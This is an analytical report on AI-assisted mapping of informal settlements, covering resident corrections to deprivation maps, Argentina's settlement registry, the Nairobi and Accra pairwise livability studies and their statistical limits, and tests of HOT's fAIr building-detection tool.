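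The mix of users affects what they correct. A national statistics institute is likely to apply its official definition consistently, while a resident may think of a neighbourhood as deprived because the taps run dry. Tareke and colleagues acknowledge that differences in local definitions of informality limit the network's accuracy. The corrections may widen these differences. Argentina's registry requires a settlement to have at least eight families, whereas Brazil's statistics institute requires more than 50 adjoining households. If users in Buenos Aires and Salvador corrected the labels by their own country's rule, the labels would be better by local standards but harder to compare between the two cities.

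Organisations also set the standard for success. The team aimed for 70–80% accuracy because users had asked for that level in a survey of 21 people. This may be enough for a planner who wants to know how much of a city is deprived. A household in a mislabelled area might want higher accuracy, especially if money depends on the map.

Tareke and colleagues report that about half of the participants surveyed were already using the project's maps and that more than 95% of the portal's users were satisfied with it. This is encouraging, since academic maps often go unused. Campomanes and colleagues found that 90% of the studies they reviewed did not assess users' needs. Still, people who attend a project's workshops are more likely than others to use its maps, and if "about half" refers to the same 21 respondents, that is about ten people.

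### The Buenos Aires registry

The best evidence for the project's approach comes from Argentina, where a field survey was used to check the model. The country's national registry of informal settlements, RENABAP, lists 6,467 neighbourhoods with an estimated 1.24 million families. RENABAP's slide presentation, *Registro Nacional de Bairros Populares*, describes how surveyors covered each settlement street by street, interviewed people who knew it well, preferably community leaders or long-standing residents, and drew its boundary.

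Registration gives residents legal benefits that people in unlisted settlements lack. Registered families can get a certificate that serves as proof of address and lets them apply for public services, and a 2018 law suspended evictions in registered neighbourhoods for 14 years.

Tareke and colleagues report that the IDEAtlas map of Buenos Aires showed newly forming settlements that were missing from the registry. RENABAP's field teams then surveyed the sites to verify the settlements and update their database. The registry's presentation lists IDEAtlas as a 2023 innovation in its updating process, which supports the researchers' account that the agency took the maps seriously.

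The network can find settlements that its own labels omit, probably because those settlements were left out for being too new. According to *Barrios Visibles*, an analysis of population undercounts in Argentina's informal settlements, the registry fixed its boundaries at cut-off dates in 2016, 2018 and 2021, so it leaves out any settlement that emerged later. A single image does not show when a settlement was founded. If a new settlement looks like the older ones on the list, the network cannot learn to ignore it and will mark it as deprived.

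Residents had helped to make the registry, but their knowledge of their own neighbourhoods did not keep it from going out of date. The network could scan the whole metropolitan area for changes, and the surveyors could find out what was really there. Dividing the work this way makes more sense for updating a registry than relying on either alone.

The episode is limited evidence of the map's accuracy, however, because Tareke and colleagues do not say how many places the network flagged or how many turned out to be settlements. If surveyors confirmed 45 of 50 flagged places, the map would be an excellent guide for fieldwork, but if they confirmed only five, it would waste most of their time. Visits to flagged places also can't reveal the settlements that the network missed. To estimate how many it missed, the teams would have to survey some places that the map showed as ordinary land.

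It is also unclear whether the newly found settlements were made public. *Barrios Visibles* describes settlements formed as the economy worsened after 2023 as entirely missing from the registry, so the field teams may have updated an internal database without publishing new boundaries. Residents gain little from having their settlement on a map until it is officially registered.

Correcting the list would not change the kinds of housing the registry covers. The registry excludes tenements, occupied buildings and state-built apartment blocks, even where the residents have no formal services or secure tenure. Officials who correct a map by the registry's rules have no reason to add these buildings, and a network trained on that map will learn to treat them as ordinary housing.

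### The portal's open and closed sections

Anyone can see the portal's open section, which shows results on a grid of 100 by 100 metres. The team coarsens this public map to protect vulnerable groups, especially where residents face eviction. A protected section holds sensitive city-level data, and users check and correct the maps there.

The coarser grid hides lanes and exact boundaries, but not the existence of a settlement. The average slum covers about one hectare, the area of one cell, so the public map can still direct someone to the right block. Coarsening could, however, remove small settlements from the public map. If a cell counts as deprived only when more than half of it is deprived, a settlement of 3,000 square metres inside one cell disappears. This would better hide its residents from developers, but also from agencies that wanted to help them.

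Restricting access to the detailed maps limits participation. Residents without an invitation can view the coarse version but can't correct the detailed one, and outside researchers can't check it for errors. The protected section was built partly for government agencies, which in many cities also carry out evictions.

The project's public dataset, *IDEABench*, may undo some of the protection that the 100-metre grid provides. Anyone can download and reuse it for free, and its labels mark deprived areas on patches of Sentinel images, presumably at the satellites' 10-metre resolution. If the patches include coordinates, or if someone can match them to the public satellite images they came from, anyone can already get detailed outlines of these areas. The release is still useful, because other researchers need such labels to test their own models. It is also unusual, since Campomanes and colleagues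 found that 92% of the studies they reviewed had not made their data and code public.

### Beyond the eight cities

In *A Global, Standardized City Segment Morphological Deprivation (CSMD) Model*, Veeravalli, Blei and colleagues trained a model on the corrected labels and applied it to 5,132 cities in 103 countries, so the labels now influence maps of places where nobody held a workshop. Karlstad University's *Urban living-condition challenges extend far beyond megacities* reports the resulting study's estimate that about 395 million people live in neighbourhoods with dense building, small structures and limited road access, conditions that can indicate deprivation. About 136 million of them live in small and medium-sized cities.

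Veeravalli and colleagues trained the model on seven cities, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for each city. This is a much stricter test than dividing one city's tiles at random. But all eight cities are large, so the test provides little evidence about small towns, the subject of the study's most striking claim. The researchers describe the model as a tool for screening and setting priorities.

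The Inter-American Development Bank's plan to map informal settlements across Latin America also draws on IDEAtlas. In May 2026, a pilot was about to begin in Paraguay's three largest cities, according to *Paraguay launches pilot project to map informal settlements using AI* (2026), a story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The country's urban planning ministry and statistics institute have joined. A specialist at the bank expected accuracy to improve significantly once local specialists corrected the data and supplied examples from their own areas.

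Inter-American Development Bank's *Fighting Poverty at Continental Scale* provides for feedback sessions with "local urban planning specialists and other stakeholders", so "local" here means mainly planners and officials. It also lists two risks to these sessions, that local governments may lack the technical capacity to check the maps or the commitment to do so. The budget is $200,000, of which $50,000 is for applying the method in one country's main cities, adjusting it after feedback and reporting the results. Where officials have no time to correct the maps, the results will depend on what the model learned elsewhere.

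## Nairobi and Accra: residents and planners judge satellite images

Researchers showed residents of Nairobi and of the Accra region in Ghana two satellite images at a time and asked which was the better place to live. They then trained models to predict the answer for places nobody had voted on. Unlike the corrections that local users made to the map of deprived areas in the eight-city project, a surveyor could not check these answers by visiting the places.

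The Nairobi project, which began in 2021, aimed to combine residents' perceptions with satellite data in models that "do not suffer from large levels of bias", according to *Community PARTIcipation*, a project page from ANAGEO at the Free University of Brussels. Bias is harder to define for an opinion than for a building outline.

### How choices between pairs become scores

Researchers call this method pairwise comparison. People usually find it easier to choose between two places than to give one place a mark out of ten, and one person's 6 may be another's 8. Statisticians then work backwards from the choices to a score for each place, often with the Bradley–Terry model. If place *i* has score *s*ᵢ and place *j* has score *s*ⱼ, the probability that a voter picks *i* is

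*P*(*i* over *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

Suppose voters compare each pair of three image tiles, A, B and C, 40 times. They pick A over B 30 times, B over C 30 times and A over C 36 times. Scores of 1.1 for A, 0 for B and −1.1 for C fit these votes, because a gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring tile a 75% chance of being picked and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance.

Scores of 6.1, 5 and 3.9 fit the votes equally well, because the formula depends only on the gaps between scores. Statisticians therefore fix the zero point by convention, usually by making all the scores add up to zero. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out that the gaps correspond to probabilities. But the votes don't show whether A, B and C are good places to live. If planners found all three pleasant and residents found all three miserable, but both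 groups preferred A to B and B to C by the same margins, their votes and scores would be the same.

Seymour, Sirl and colleagues (2020) compared groups of judges within this limit in *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley-Terry Model*. They collected 75,078 comparisons from 224 local people in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, who judged which of two districts was more affluent. In their model, each district has a shared score, plus one adjustment for men and one for women, and each group's adjustments add up to zero across the city. The model can therefore show which districts women consider poorer than men do, relative to the rest of the city, but not whether women consider the whole city poorer. Men and women mostly agreed, with exceptions such as Hananasif, an inner-city district that women saw as considerably more deprived than men did. Students and other judges did not differ detectably.

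The standard model also needs a lot of votes. When Seymour and colleagues used only the first two days of voting, five of the 452 districts had lost every comparison. The model has no best finite score for such a district, because lowering the score always improves the fit. The team therefore assumed that neighbouring districts tend to be similar, so votes about one also affect the scores of others nearby. This cut the average error on the two-day data from 0.523 to 0.267, measured against scores from the full dataset. The assumption could blur the boundary between a slum and a wealthy district next to it, although the team still found sharp changes in the city centre.

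### Nairobi: more than a million votes

The Nairobi votes came from an extension of SLUMAP, a project that develops methods for mapping deprived areas in African cities from satellite images. According to SLUMAP's *PARTIMAP*, the team selected nearly 2,000 squares of 100 by 100 metres in Nairobi's informal settlements and prepared a high-resolution satellite image of each. In 21 workshops across seven settlements, 186 participants chose between pairs of images on their phones, casting more than a million votes.

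SLUMAP reports that satellite images can reliably replace ground photographs in such workshops after a short training session. This is plausible because deciding which of two areas is more crowded takes less skill than tracing every building from above, a task in which trained residents of Korogocho and Viwandani had misread many roofs. But agreement between the two kinds of picture would not show that either is enough to judge a place, since neither shows the price of water or whether a lane is safe at night.

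The researchers converted the votes into a deprivation score for each square and trained models to predict the score from the image. *AI perceives like a local* (Abascal, Vanhuysse and colleagues, 2024) found that deep learning, which learns its own visual features from the image, predicted the score better than conventional machine learning. SLUMAP's summary describes the best model, which used ordinary colour images, as highly accurate but gives no figure. The most influential features included building and street density, open space, roof colour, waste piles and rivers. Residents had mentioned similar things, which suggests that the models relied on some of the features people looked at.

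The million votes came from only 186 people, who cast about 5,400 each on average, so they are weaker evidence about public opinion than their number suggests. By contrast, *Deep Learning the City* (Dubey, Naik and colleagues, 2016) used 1.17 million comparisons of street photographs from 81,630 online volunteers, about 14 each. Repeated votes do make the scores less noisy. In Nairobi, each square appeared in about 1,000 comparisons, so its score should be a stable average of what the 186 participants preferred. Whether other residents of the seven settlements would have voted the same way depends on how the team chose the participants.

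According to *liveability mapping workshops in Nairobi, Kenya*, researchers have since repeated the vote, collecting new data for 2023 to compare with the 2019 dataset. The scores still have no zero point, so if every settlement had improved by the same amount since 2019, voters would make the same choices and the scores would not move. To detect such an improvement, voters would have to compare images from 2019 directly with images from 2023.

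### Accra: separate models for residents and planners

The Nairobi study covered only informal settlements and used expensive satellite images. In *Whose city is it?*, Campomanes, Abascal and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a whole urban area and had planners as well as residents judge the images. They divided 272 square kilometres of Accra, Tema and Ashaiman into 6,800 tiles of 200 by 200 metres.

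Those tiles form 23.1 million possible pairs, far too many for people to compare, so the team chose 660 tiles to represent the range of neighbourhoods. They sorted the tiles by type of built-up area, using an existing global map. They split each type into a denser group, which they treated as informal, and a less dense group, which they treated as formal, and drew about a tenth of the tiles at random from each group.

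Seventy-one residents of deprived urban areas voted in six community workshops, three in Accra and three in and around Tema. Fifteen people with expertise in urban planning voted in a separate planners' workshop. They included local officials, academics, and people from NGOs and civil society. After a half-hour introduction, which included practice at reading satellite images, participants voted for an hour. Residents cast 30,360 votes and planners cast 5,931, which is around 400 per person in both groups, or one every eight or nine seconds. At that speed, the votes probably record first impressions.

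The team trained three neural networks, one on the residents' votes, one on the planners' and one on an equal mixture. Each network processed two images with the same layers, compared the results and predicted which image the voter had picked. The voters had seen detailed Google Earth images, but the networks used free Sentinel-1 radar images. At 10 metres per pixel, each tile was only 20 pixels wide. The networks could therefore learn how dense or green an area was, but not whether a road was paved or a roof was rusting, unless those details correlated with something visible to radar.

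| Network trained on | Number of voters | Votes used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' votes | 15 | 5,931 | 0.62 |
| Equal mixture | 86 | 11,862 | 0.65 |
| Residents' votes | 71 | 30,360 | 0.68 |

To map the whole area, each network then picked one tile from each of the same roughly 860,000 pairs. The team converted these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system designed for ranking players of online games. Every tile starts with the same rating, which goes up when the network picks that tile and down when it picks the other one. The team then rescaled each network's ratings to run from 0 to 1.

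The three maps differed a lot. The average score was 0.72 on the planners' map and 0.52 on the residents' map, and the planners' score was higher in 82% of tiles. Planners favoured the less congested districts between Accra and Tema, while most of the areas residents rated highly were around the international airport. Only residents gave low scores to dense areas on the coast, and only planners gave low scores to dense areas along creeks and rivers. Both groups gave low scores to Accra New Town, a crowded deprived area. The team concludes that planners overlook residents' preferences, such as avoiding the coast, and that models of a city's livability should include communities' views.

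If these results hold, an AI map of where life is good depends on who labelled the images. But the maps may differ for other reasons, and the study's method does not support its main comparison, that planners rate the city higher.

### Whether planners rate the city higher

The average scores of 0.72 and 0.52 come from pairwise choices, so they can't be read as approval ratings. In each pair, one tile wins and the other loses, so a planner who liked the whole city would record as many losses as one who hated it.

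TrueSkill has the same limit. All tiles start at the same rating, and each vote raises one tile's rating by roughly as much as it lowers the other's, so the average stays close to its starting point regardless of who votes. The difference between 0.72 and 0.52 must therefore come mainly from the last step, the rescaling to 0–1. The table uses invented ratings for five tiles to show how this could happen. In the table, both groups have the same average rating and rank the tiles in the same order.

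| Tile | Residents' rating | Residents' score after rescaling | Planners' rating | Planners' score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 20 | 0.25 | 27 | 0.81 |
| R | 25 | 0.50 | 28 | 0.86 |
| S | 30 | 0.75 | 29 | 0.90 |
| T | 35 | 1 | 31 | 1 |
| Average | 25 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.71 |

After rescaling, the planners' average is far higher than the residents', and their score is higher for every tile except the two at the ends. This includes tile S, which the planners rate lower than the residents do before rescaling. The planners' scores are higher because they rate tile P so far below the others that the rest bunch near the top of the scale.

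The published averages fit this explanation. An average of 0.72 means that the lowest-scoring tile on the planners' map is about two and a half times as far from the average as the highest-scoring tile is. The planners' network may have learned to give low scores to a minority of very dense tiles without distinguishing much between the others. That would not mean that planners thought more highly of the city.

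The mixed network's average also suggests that the scales don't match. Its map averages 0.48, below both the residents' 0.52 and the planners' 0.72. If the scores measured approval on a common scale, mixing the two groups' votes should produce an average between theirs.

The same problem affects two other comparisons in the study. Campomanes and colleagues report a median score of 0.85 for the planners' highly rated clusters and 0.59 for the residents', and infer that an area residents find highly livable may not meet planners' standards. They also report that residents' low-rated clusters score higher than the planners', and suggest that this may reflect residents' sense of belonging and knowledge of local jobs. Residents did mention jobs several times in the workshops, so the explanation may be right, but the scores are not evidence for it.

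Two changes would make the comparison valid. The team could compare ranks, so a tile in the top fifth of the planners' map and the bottom fifth of the residents' map would count as a disagreement. The team could also find out whether planners rate the city higher overall by asking both groups a question with a fixed meaning, such as whether they would be content to live in each of 100 places.

### What the accuracy figures measure

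Both networks learned something, since their accuracies of 0.62 and 0.68 are better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. How good they are depends on how much voters agree. If 70% of residents would pick the same image in a typical pair, even a perfect network would be right only about 70% of the time, so 0.68 would be excellent, but it would be poor if 90% would pick the same one. The team does not report how often two residents, or two planners, made the same choice.

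Campomanes and colleagues instead compare their accuracies with the 0.64–0.73 that Dubey and colleagues achieved with about 370,000 pairs of street photographs, but the two tasks differ too much for the comparison to be very informative. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the voters saw. *Exploring the Relation of Livability Mapping and Flood Exposure Analysis* (Campomanes, Trento Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar model made confident predictions for pairs of very different images and uncertain ones for pairs of similar images. The Accra team chose its 660 tiles to be varied, which probably made many of the pairs easy.

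The residents' network may have scored higher than the planners' network simply because it was trained on five times as many votes. The mixed network had twice as many votes as the planners' network and scored 0.03 higher, and the residents' network had two and a half times as many as the mixed one and scored another 0.03 higher. The team notes the difference in votes but suggests that more votes from planners would not necessarily make them more consistent. It could have tested whether the number of votes explains the gap by training a network on 5,931 randomly chosen residents' votes. If that network had also scored about 0.62, there would be no reason to think planners are harder to predict.

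The test votes may also share tiles with the training votes. Each of the 660 tiles appeared in about 92 residents' votes and 18 planners' votes. The team split the data into five parts and tested each network on the part it had not trained on, but does not say whether it split the votes or the tiles. If it split the votes, nearly every tile in a test pair would also have appeared in training, a weakness the SLUM-i benchmark shares. A network's accuracy on the other 6,140 tiles, which supplied most of the map, could then be lower than its test accuracy.

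TrueSkill's measure of uncertainty can't show whether the ratings are right. The team increased the number of comparisons until at least 98% of tiles had very stable ratings. But the network cast the votes at this stage, so a stable rating shows only that the network has compared a tile often enough. If the network is biased against a certain kind of roof, 200 more comparisons will give tiles with that roof a stable rating that is too low.

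More seriously, the team scored each network only against its own group's votes. Scoring it against the other group's votes as well would need no new data. If the network trained on residents' votes predicted the planners' votes as well as the planners' own network does, that would suggest that the two groups judged images in much the same way, and that much of the difference between their maps came from the smaller number of planners' votes. If it did clearly worse, that would be good evidence of a real disagreement.

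The study includes one check of how well the network reproduced the human votes. The team measured how closely each tile's win rate followed greenness, tree cover and the distance between buildings. For residents, the network's correlations with these features were about 80% to 98% as strong as those in the votes, but for planners they were only 21% to 40% as strong. Campomanes and colleagues attribute this to differences among the planners, who had varied professional backgrounds and sometimes recognised the places in the images. Too few votes would have the same effect. Whatever the cause, the planners' map reflects their votes poorly, so differences between the two maps are weak evidence of differences between the two groups.

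### The coast and the river

The rescaling problem doesn't affect the finding about the coast. The team identified clusters of high and low scores with a statistic that compares each tile and its neighbours with the average of the same map, so moving the zero point or stretching the scale doesn't change the result. The coastal cluster therefore shows that the residents' network, but not the planners', ranked dense areas near the sea low compared with the rest of the city.

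It still depends on the planners' network, which may have missed a dislike of the coast that planners expressed. The simplest check would be to leave out both networks and compare how often residents and planners picked coastal tiles, since both groups voted on tiles from the same sample of 660.

It is uncertain why residents marked down the coast. The team suggests environmental risks or a lack of social infrastructure, which planners might undervalue. Campomanes, Trento Oliveira and colleagues found that the areas with the lowest livability scores in Ghana, Kenya and Mozambique were also the most exposed to flooding, which would fit a fear of floods. But dense settlements tend to get low scores, and poor people often build on flood-prone land because it is cheap, so crowding alone could produce the same pattern. Flood risk also doesn't explain why residents were less troubled than planners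 by dense areas along rivers and creeks, since the same study found that exposed settlements often lie there. Interviews with residents of coastal communities such as Opetekwei would be a better way to find out.

Other researchers could use the team's published data to test further whether the maps reflect real differences of opinion. The residents' 30,360 votes are enough for five separate sets of 5,931, the size of the planners' set. If maps made from those five sets closely resembled each other and all differed from the planners' map, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. If they varied as much among themselves as they did from the planners' map, the study would have shown little about whether it matters who labels the images.

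### Treating residents as one group

The team acknowledges that it treated each group as if its members thought alike. The more residents disagree, the more this can distort the results. Suppose voters in central Accra prefer a dense tile near a market to a quiet green tile 80% of the time, because they trade there, and an equal number of voters in Tema prefer it only 20% of the time. The pooled votes split evenly, and the two tiles get the same score. Residents would look indifferent on the map, even though the two communities have strong and opposite preferences.

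The team could have looked for this by training a separate network on each community's votes. The six community workshops averaged about 5,000 votes each, nearly as many as the planners cast, so each network could have been about as reliable as the planners'.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that groups within a population often differ little in their judgements, but sometimes differ a lot. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, asked 1,000 people in five countries to compare street images on ten qualities, such as how safe or lively a place looked. They compared groups by gender, age, income, education and ethnicity, and found only eight significant differences among hundreds of possible combinations of group, quality and place. Most were between men and women, and most were about safety. They found none in Santiago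 or Singapore, but small groups make real differences hard to detect. Together with the Dar es Salaam study, this suggests that men and women often agree about a city in general but disagree about particular places, and that a single pooled score would hide those disagreements.

Recruitment in Accra took account of gender and age, but community leaders helped to choose the residents, so tenants and recent migrants may have been under-represented, as in the seven settlements mapped for the health survey. *On Their Own Terms*, published in Urban Affairs Review, reports that many residents of two Accra settlements complained that chiefs, councillors and politically connected people filter their voices and pursue their own agendas.

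Voting speed also distorted the data, because the app set no limit on votes and so gave quick voters more influence on the network than slow ones. In Dar es Salaam, men made up 60% of the judges but cast 72% of the votes, partly because women took longer over each comparison. The organisers also excluded a judge who had made over 2,000 comparisons that looked spurious. Giving each participant's votes equal total weight would remove the quick voters' extra influence without discarding data.

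### Judging a place or judging a picture

The Nairobi and Accra projects use residents' knowledge differently from the Dar es Salaam study. In Dar es Salaam, judges first marked the parts of the city they knew. They then judged two districts at a time, seeing each district's name with its image, and could answer that they didn't know one of them. Their votes drew on what they had seen and heard about those districts.

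In Accra, voters chose between images without needing to know the places shown. A resident of Old Fadama who saw a tile from the far side of Tema could judge only its appearance. Residents contributed their sense of which visible features make a place good or bad to live in, such as the gaps between buildings, which several participants valued for "ventilation". This knowledge can apply to thousands of tiles that no voter has visited, which the Dar es Salaam method can't do without assumptions about neighbours. But it can't show that a tidy-looking neighbourhood, such as Kathmandu's Bajra Nagar, lacks services. Campomanes and colleagues accept that their images don't show overcrowding inside homes, which they call a key feature of deprivation.

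Residents' labels may not keep bias out of models if they are based on images alone, because such labels leave out the same things no matter who votes. Local knowledge of a specific place could correct for this, but only if the project tells voters which place they are judging and lets them use what they know.

### Votes from the Netherlands

If residents contribute only a general sense of what looks livable, outsiders might be able to supply it more cheaply. Hage (2025) tested this in *How Local Perspectives Matter*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University. Fifty-six participants in the Netherlands compared satellite images of the Accra-Tema region. A model trained on their votes and a model trained on local votes both scored the same area.

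The two models agreed closely in compact low-rise areas and only weakly in open low-rise ones. This suggests that outsiders could stand in for locals when judging dense housing, but not more spacious districts. The Dutch participants also tended to prefer green space and surface water. Accra's residents rated the coast lower, so people in Utrecht may find the sea attractive where people in Opetekwei see it as a problem.

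The two studies disagree about greenery. Hage reports that local participants preferred less of it, while Campomanes and colleagues found that residents tended to pick greener tiles and named green space as a major reason for their choices. The difference may come from the analysis. Greener tiles usually have fewer buildings, so residents may have picked them mainly for their space, and greenery could appear to make tiles less attractive once a model accounts for building density. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is a safe basis for advice about planting trees.

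A ready-made model can also bring outsiders' preferences into a map. Quintana and colleagues compared their participants' scores with predictions from a model trained on the dataset of Dubey and colleagues, whose volunteers came from around the world. The model's median scores were 15% to 70% higher for positive qualities such as safety and beauty, and mostly lower for negative ones. Quintana and colleagues conclude that such models need local context. But scores from two separate sets of comparisons have no common zero point, so part of the gap may exist because the streets in the newer study looked better than the average street in the older collection.

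### What bias means when the label is an opinion

A building outline is wrong if it leaves out a home, but a planner and a resident who prefer different neighbourhoods have not made this kind of error. Saying that residents' votes remove the bias in planners' votes is therefore misleading. Using residents' votes instead replaces one group's preferences with another's. That may be a good decision, because residents have to live with the result, but the reasons for it are moral and political.

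Votes can still misrepresent what people think. The Accra residents' map is meant to show the preferences of people in deprived areas. If the workshops had too few tenants, and tenants have different preferences, the map is statistically biased against them. Asking a random sample of households to vote would show how far the workshop votes differed from those of the wider community. The seven-settlement health survey drew such a sample from its household lists.

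A network can also predict some residents' votes less accurately than others'. The overall accuracy of 0.68 on residents' votes would not show this, just as the single figure for Lagos might not. An agency using the map would then follow some communities' wishes more closely than others'. Testing the network separately on each workshop's votes would show whether its accuracy differs between them.

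Another error comes from treating an opinion as a measurement of something else. The Nairobi voters chose the better place to live, and the researchers called the result a score of perceived deprivation, but people may prefer a place that is more deprived in some respects. For someone without bus fare, a crowded settlement within walking distance of factories may be a better place to live than a remote estate with running water. The residents' votes would make the settlement look less deprived, and an agency that used the score to decide where to lay water pipes would send them to the estate, which already has water. The map would harm the voters even though their votes were honest and accurate. Asking about water directly would avoid this.

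Campomanes and colleagues used equal numbers of votes from planners and residents for the mixed network, so each planner had nearly five times as much influence as each resident. They describe the result as a potential middle ground. They also cite an estimate that about half of the population of metropolitan Accra lives in deprived areas. The other half had no workshop of its own, unless the 15 planners are counted as representing it. Giving every adult in the city equal weight would be equally defensible and would produce a different map. Because no weighting is neutral, publishing the separate maps, as the team did, is more informative than publishing a mixture.

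Livability maps carry the same eviction risk as other maps of these areas. BELSPO (2022), the Belgian science policy office that funded the Nairobi work, also mentions this risk. A map made from residents' votes might be more useful to a developer than an official one, because it appears to show that residents rate the place poorly. Nobody at the workshops voted on whether to clear the low-scoring settlements, so the maps are not evidence that residents would support clearance.

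## Know Your City 2.0: residents check maps drafted remotely and by software

Know Your City 2.0 maps buildings, which residents can check in person. Slum Dwellers International launched the original Know Your City campaign in 2014, and its residents' counts later showed the gaps in population grids. The new version adds drone images, software and OpenStreetMap. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Know Your City 2.0* lists local slum federations, the University of Chicago and the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) among the partners.

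Residents correct a draft map that someone else has made, as in the seven settlements mapped for the health project, but here software may have drawn part of it.

### From the drone to the doorstep

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Going Local Webinar* (2026) lists HOT's usual steps as aerial imaging, remote mapping, AI-assisted mapping and then fieldwork. In Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, residents also make the images. *City-Scale Open Community Drone Mapping* (2025) describes how 13 residents photographed the whole city by drone in April and May 2025. They came from the city council, the federation of slum residents, an NGO that supports it and the local OpenStreetMap group. Each pixel in their images covers less than 5 centimetres of ground, so a home two metres square fills at least 1,600 pixels, compared with 16 in a satellite image with typical 50-centimetre pixels.

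Experienced remote mappers then trace the buildings. The project's organisers say that residents and local NGOs are best placed to do the fieldwork but need an accurate base map. Tracing is difficult even with sharper images. *Using a 3d mesh to support more accurate mapping with slum communities* (2024), by a HOT project worker who posts as pedrito1414, describes tracing Kolleh Town, a Freetown settlement where roofs overlap at different heights and what looks like one structure can be several buildings. The mappers used a 3D model, made from the drone photographs, that they could tilt to see where one roof passed under another. pedrito1414 thinks this vastly improved accuracy but gives no measurements.

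The project lists 15 settlements in Freetown, Monrovia, Accra and Mwanza as mapped remotely, all 100% complete and 100% validated. These figures describe progress in HOT's Tasking Manager, where validation means another mapper has checked the tracing against the image. They don't show that anyone has visited the buildings.

Fieldworkers take the draft map into the settlement on a phone. In Cockle Bay, one of Freetown's largest informal settlements, the local OpenStreetMap group trained three community members and mapped every building, along with toilets, drains and utility poles, according to *oman grant*, the group's account of the project. A team of three can check many buildings, but it has only its own members' knowledge of who lives where.

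Like the draft maps in the eight cities, these drafts affect where checkers look. Fieldworkers can easily spot an outline with no building under it, but nothing prompts them to look for a home missing from the draft, or for a room at the back of a building whose outline looks correct from the lane.

### How fAIr learns from a sample

fAIr is HOT's free tool for detecting buildings in aerial images. HOT built it after a pilot in Tanzania and elsewhere in Africa, in which Microsoft's models performed poorly in rural areas, informal settlements and slums. In a talk on the tool, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team blamed training images that looked very different from these places. fAIr therefore starts from a base model, which developers have already trained to find buildings in general, and adapts it to one area.

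The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *User Manual for fAIr* describes how to make training labels. A user picks a drone image from OpenAerialMap, a free image library, and draws a boundary around a sample area. fAIr imports the building outlines that OpenStreetMap already has for that area. The user corrects them against the image, uploads the corrections to OpenStreetMap and imports the outlines again as labels.

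The software cuts the sample into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, sets some aside, and continues the base model's training on the rest, a step called fine-tuning. After each pass through the training tiles, it tests the model on the tiles it set aside. It keeps the version with the best score so that the model doesn't simply memorise the sample, as Zanchetta (2024) explains in *Assessing the performance of AI-assisted mapping of building footprints for OSM*.

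The user publishes the adapted model, moves to a similar area nearby and clicks "Detect". One of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's newer models, *dinov3s-buildings*, has a default confidence cut-off of 0.4371. The software simplifies the resulting outlines. A mapper accepts, edits or discards each outline and sends the result to OpenStreetMap. Mappers can also submit feedback for retraining, and a project manager reviews that feedback.

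None of these steps requires a resident. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team expects users to start from a fully mapped and validated area, but remote mappers can supply one. fAIr would then learn from how those mappers interpreted the roofs, and residents' findings would reach the model only if someone retrained it after the fieldwork. Know Your City 2.0 lists fAIr among its tools but does not report how much of each draft the software drew, or at what stage anyone trained it.

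Northeastern University also plans to involve residents in making building data for informal settlements, with four partner sites in Africa. Its *AI for Civic Data Production* sets out aims but does not describe who draws or checks the labels, so it adds no evidence about how well involving residents works.

### Accuracy where homes touch

Zanchetta trained fAIr's original model on sample areas from 16 urban regions. In preliminary results, the model did worse in dense regions than in sparse or grid-like ones on every measure except recall. It did best in refugee camps, and worse on cement roofs than on metal ones. Azam Basti in Karachi, where remote volunteers could not separate the buildings, has mostly concrete roofs.

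High recall in dense areas may be a warning sign, because a model that fills the gaps between crowded homes joins them together but still marks nearly every building pixel correctly. Suppose two homes, each five metres square, stand half a metre apart, and the model draws one shape around both. Of the 52.5 square metres it marks, 50 are building, so its pixel precision is 95% and its recall is 100%. But each home covers only 48% of the shape, just under the 50% overlap usually needed to count as a detection, so the model has detected neither home when scored by building.

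In November 2024, Masaryk University in the Czech Republic compared fAIr, an AI-assisted mapping tool, with ordinary tracing in JOSM, a standard OpenStreetMap editor. Twenty-six people mapped for 45 minutes in each, and validators then judged the buildings they had mapped (Masaryk University, *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr*, 2025).

| Mappers | Buildings correct, by hand | Buildings correct, with fAIr | Buildings per minute, by hand | Buildings per minute, with fAIr |
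|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 beginners | 79% | 80% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 12 experienced | 93% | 75% | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| All | 86% | 78% | 4.2 | 2.0 |

Experienced mappers made almost four times as many errors per building with fAIr as without it. Participants reported that the software often combined separate buildings into one outline, especially in complex areas, including densely built ones. The mappers seem to have left the draft's mistakes in place, but the test can't establish that because it also compared two editors. fAIr's first version made complex shapes hard to draw, whereas JOSM has specialised building tools. HOT has since added a different type of model. The 24 test areas were spread around the world, and the participants were not residents of them.

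### Ready-made footprints

A project could also start from one of the published footprint datasets, but these have similar problems. Google's annotators drew single shapes around groups of homes they could not separate, which would encourage a model to merge neighboring homes. Sirko and colleagues also found that their model tended to split large buildings in Cairo into several smaller ones.

Google also publishes confidence cut-offs for users who want, say, 90% of the outlines they keep to be correct. Each cut-off applies to a map cell averaging roughly 300,000 square kilometres, which can cover several cities and the countryside between them. If the model is less confident about closely packed homes, a user who applies the cut-off will delete more real buildings in crowded neighbourhoods than in spacious suburbs.

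In the World Bank benchmark, Balogun and colleagues found that Overture Maps contained 16% more buildings than the reference maps in a typical study area, but only 9% more building area. Outlines that matched no real building tended to be small. The team thinks the software may be splitting buildings into pieces or including minor structures. Another dataset, 3D-GloBFP, came within 5% of the total building area but included only 45% of the buildings. It could be used to estimate a city's total building stock, but it misses too many buildings to guide fieldworkers from door to door.

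The datasets are probably less accurate in informal settlements than these results suggest. The reference maps include informal settlements in Cape Town, but the team doesn't report a separate score for them. The test's minimum building size of 20 square metres would also exclude every home researchers measured in Kaula Bandar. Two of the three footprint datasets did worse where the average building was smaller than 80 square metres.

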